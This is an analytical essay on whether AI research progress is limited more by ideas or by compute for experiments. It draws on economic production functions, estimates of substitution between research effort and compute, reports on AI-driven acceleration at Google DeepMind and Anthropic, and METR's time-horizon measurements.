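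In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's readers discussed a possible exception. One cited Steven Byrnes for the claim that a model trained by imitation can't later become a continual learner and must be trained as one from the start. If so, companies might have to abandon much of what they have scaled. Another reader replied that Byrnes's essay did not go that far. Byrnes had said he was not commenting on whether developers could change later training to allow continual learning, though he believed they could not. The same reader suggested a commercial reason for the lack of progress. Companies replace their models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version.

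### Sutskever's forecast and the models of 2026

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He expected them to keep improving, but not to produce an AI that learns as well as a person. He thought such an AI was 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045.

A year later, progress shows no sign of petering out. Models have mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, proved famous conjectures and improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index. Anyone who took the interview to mean that progress was about to stall was wrong. But Sutskever gave no date for the slowdown, and he stressed in a clarification soon afterwards that "something important" would continue to be missing, which rapid improvement alone doesn't contradict.

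Some results count against his underlying claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people. In one online debate, a sceptic argued that models beat new benchmarks every year only because benchmarks consist of easily checked problems, and proposed testing them on new games against average people. ARC-AGI-3 is close to that test, and GPT-6 Astra generally outplayed the human testers on it. But models still do worse than freelancers on most paid projects, and no public result shows one learning a profession over months as a person would. His doubt about a hundredfold increase in scale remains untested, because companies disclose too little to show how much of the year's progress came from compute.

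Other forecasters disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, within Sutskever's range, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

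Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has moved towards scale. In the 2025 interview he said it had enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and a supply of chips that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", and notes that SSI had not released any notable models or papers. He has said little about the research except that it concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions" (The Decoder, *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*).

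In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one of SSI's investors expected the company's first model within days. The article also reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document. There seem to be no confirmed reports of a launch since then, so outsiders can't yet judge the method. If the method works only after SSI has ten times the compute, it will be another example of an algorithm that needed scale.

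## Is progress now held back by ideas or by the compute to test them?

Nobody outside SSI knows whether its method will work in a large model, and the company may not know until it has the chips to try. The same difficulty affects any algorithm whose benefit grows with scale, because researchers need a large training run to find out that it helps. The field may therefore seem to lack ideas when it actually lacks the compute to test them.

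### How developers test an idea

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method needs twice as much compute as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but its compute-equivalent gain grows as C^0.1, where C is the compute used in the run. It would break even at about 10²¹ FLOPs and cut the compute needed 2.5-fold at 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it only at 10¹⁸ would give up on it, and a single run at 10²¹ uses as much compute as a thousand at 10¹⁸.

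To save compute, developers usually train small models of several sizes with both the old and new methods, fit a scaling law to each method's results, and extrapolate both to the size they want. They then test promising ideas in larger runs, and only a few ideas reach the final model.

Small errors grow quickly over such distances. In one of Barkeshli and colleagues' fits, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178). If a developer measures up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and overestimates the new method's exponent by just 0.005, the forecast for 10²⁵ will misjudge the compute needed by a factor of

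10^(5 × 0.005/0.178) ≈ 1.4.

Many individual improvements save no more than that.

Some problems hardly show in small runs, such as the flaw in OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. A method that works in a small network may also make a large one unstable. Small runs can also make a useful method look ineffective. For example, reinforcement learning on reasoning would have looked almost useless in a model too weak to find any correct answers.

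### What would 100 times the research effort achieve?

Economists use a production function to describe how two inputs combine. A common one for research is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where K is the compute for experiments, L is research effort and Y is research output. All three equal 1 at the start. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other.

Suppose AI multiplies research effort by 100 while compute stays the same. If ρ = −1, output is

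1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98,

so it only doubles. If ρ = 0.5, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

When ρ = −1, research is like a day that a researcher splits evenly between thinking and waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times faster almost eliminates the first half but doesn't shorten the second. When ρ = 0.5, better thinking reduces the need for experiments, for example because researchers spot bad ideas earlier or design one test that replaces several.

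Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| ρ | σ | Output with 2× the effort | 10× | 100× | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The three cases give almost the same output when effort doubles. It is therefore hard to tell which case applies by looking at ordinary changes in staffing, even though they imply completely different forecasts for a world with very cheap AI researchers.

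### Why the estimates of substitution disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from companies' spending. If a company minimises its costs, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should lead it to use σ% more compute per researcher. They collected 27 yearly records covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that they estimated σ at 2.58. With that value, the formula above would give about 35 times the output for 100 times the effort.

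Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute).

Here x accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs. If a run one-thousandth the size of the largest model gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra effort achieves nothing without more experiments.

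The two versions interpret the same history differently. Each operation became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. One version interprets this as companies replacing labour with cheap operations, while the other interprets it as companies buying experiments they needed even as the price rose. So the disagreement is largely about whether researchers can learn enough from small runs.

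The data can't settle whether ideas or compute now hold back progress. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. A different constant ratio would not change their estimates of σ. But in the second version, the assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, and they accept that this estimate could be badly wrong.

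The first version's result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and 100 times the effort would then give about 7 times the output. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but this drop in σ changes the inputs from substitutes to complements.

Later work has not produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu co-wrote it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model.

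Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give their teams random amounts of staff time and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that need compute to pay off

Even if researchers could find good algorithms without large experiments, they might need more compute to benefit from them. Most studies assume that a model's capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, so a better algorithm helps at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative,

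C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

| A | T | C if C = A × T | C if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the second row, algorithms are 100 times better, but under the alternative model this brings no benefit until compute also grows. A company whose AI invented such algorithms would still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

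The model is an exaggerated version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most measured algorithmic progress came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. But Cunningham and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that developers may have discovered such algorithms because they were scaling up. Developers expected to have much more compute soon, so they had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to those methods and continue to make progress.

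The work on training with scarce text gives the rival explanation some support, since researchers quickly found large gains once they fixed the amount of text. But those gains mostly came from using extra compute to save data, so they don't show that equally large savings in compute are possible. No leading company has stopped scaling for long enough to test this explanation directly.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

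Cunningham and colleagues also ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms would have to make models more capable, and the more capable models would have to find the next improvements even faster. The condition is

(g_A/g_R) × r × 6.5 > 1.

Here g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. The number r is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 6.5 comes from how fast the index rises with compute.

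They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1 and r must be above 0.15. In other words, a model that scores one point higher must make the company's research at least 15% more productive. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. Spread over those points, the gain is

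4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research was not yet accelerating by itself, and add that the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and staff time is only one input to research. They also think the true figure has been rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and previous estimates of that rate disagree. If efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the threshold rises to about 23%. If it grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough. We can use the formula to see which measurements matter, but we can't yet tell from the available numbers which side of the threshold companies are on.

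### How companies divide their compute

Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are similar. This split differs greatly from the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, perhaps partly because the two sources count different things as research.

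The split suggests that testing ideas is very valuable, since companies could otherwise put much more compute into their final models. But it doesn't prove that compute is the bottleneck. Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on staff, and this division maximises its research output. A 1% increase in compute would raise output by about 0.67%, and a 1% increase in staff by about 0.33%. But the extra compute would cost twice as much as the extra staff, so another dollar spent on either would add the same output. Compute is therefore the bottleneck only if the inputs are compared by equal percentage increases rather than equal spending.

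### No speed-up at Google DeepMind?

If ideas and the work of trying them out were the main limit, companies should progress faster once AI does much of that work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

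This is what we would expect if writing code was never the main limit. If coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can replace the other half, even infinitely fast coding can at most double their output. This example comes from a discussion of an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One participant in the discussion said they were testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

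A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, instead emphasised the use of AI to help build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, he called this a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If new ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort each year just to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. The index would then rise steadily even though AI was contributing a great deal. AI's contribution may also have grown during those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic than the report. Neither account separates the effect of AI from that of extra compute.

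### A faster pace at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

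The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the part of the report most relevant to this question.

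Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if the estimate is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She then assumes ρ = 0, which means that research output is the square root of the product of effort and compute. With the same compute, effort must rise by the square of the speed-up, or between 4-fold and 9-fold. Since researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, she suggests the figure may now be about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

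With ρ = −1, extra effort alone could at most double research output. So if research really sped up two- to threefold while experimental compute grew only at its usual rate, that would be strong evidence that researchers can partly replace experiments with thought.

But experimental compute may have grown faster too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

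labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share would give AI 44% of the credit, consistent with his conclusion that AI's share is below half.

This correction is useful because ruling out training compute doesn't rule out compute for experiments. However, it rests on an argument about what Anthropic had reason to do. If AI's help was also the reason the company bought the extra compute, AI could still be credited with starting the process. But the public evidence doesn't show whether the extra researchers would have achieved much without the extra chips, which matters more for identifying the bottleneck than what gets the credit.

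### METR's results on research tasks

METR also tests directly what AI can do in research. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

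p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 7 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

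The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

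Success on METR's tasks may also overstate what models can do inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times longer than what models could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google. The two kinds of task are not equivalent, because work inside a company is messier and harder to grade. But the gap fits Google's report that people still help with most code changes.

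Models did much worse when METR asked them to judge what is worth doing. They designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a model that is better at running experiments than at choosing them makes only part of research easier.

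An earlier METR experiment suggests that AI can run short of ideas even when tests are cheap. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. More compute for experiments would have helped these agents very little, though their results come from a single run and newer models may do better.

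### If AI made ideas cheap

Whether compute would then become the bottleneck depends on ρ. Suppose research effort has already risen 100-fold and a company can double either compute or effort once more:

| ρ | Extra output from doubling compute | Extra output from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 89% |

If ideas and experiments are complements, compute becomes almost all that matters. If they are good substitutes, research effort remains the bottleneck even after it increases 100-fold, because each improvement in thinking still saves many experiments. The claim that plentiful ideas must make compute scarce therefore assumes that the two are complements, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

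Ideas and compute seem more likely to be complements for algorithms that work only at scale, since a developer eventually has to run the large experiment. An agent can instead test better hardware-specific code quickly on a few chips, although the chips' capacity limits the gains. AI might also become better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's second version and give a company more useful experiments from the same chips.

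AI researchers need chips themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at no more than 1%. Whitfill and Wu write total research effort as

L = H + A × K_inf/c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf the compute that runs AI researchers, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The constant c is the compute that one AI researcher needs when A is 1. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers without any new chips.

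Better algorithms make research runs and the final training run more efficient by the same factor, so they don't increase the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. Extra chips don't either, if the company makes its largest model bigger in proportion. If research is mainly short of experiments that large, a company could run more of them by using a larger share of its compute for research and letting its biggest models grow more slowly.
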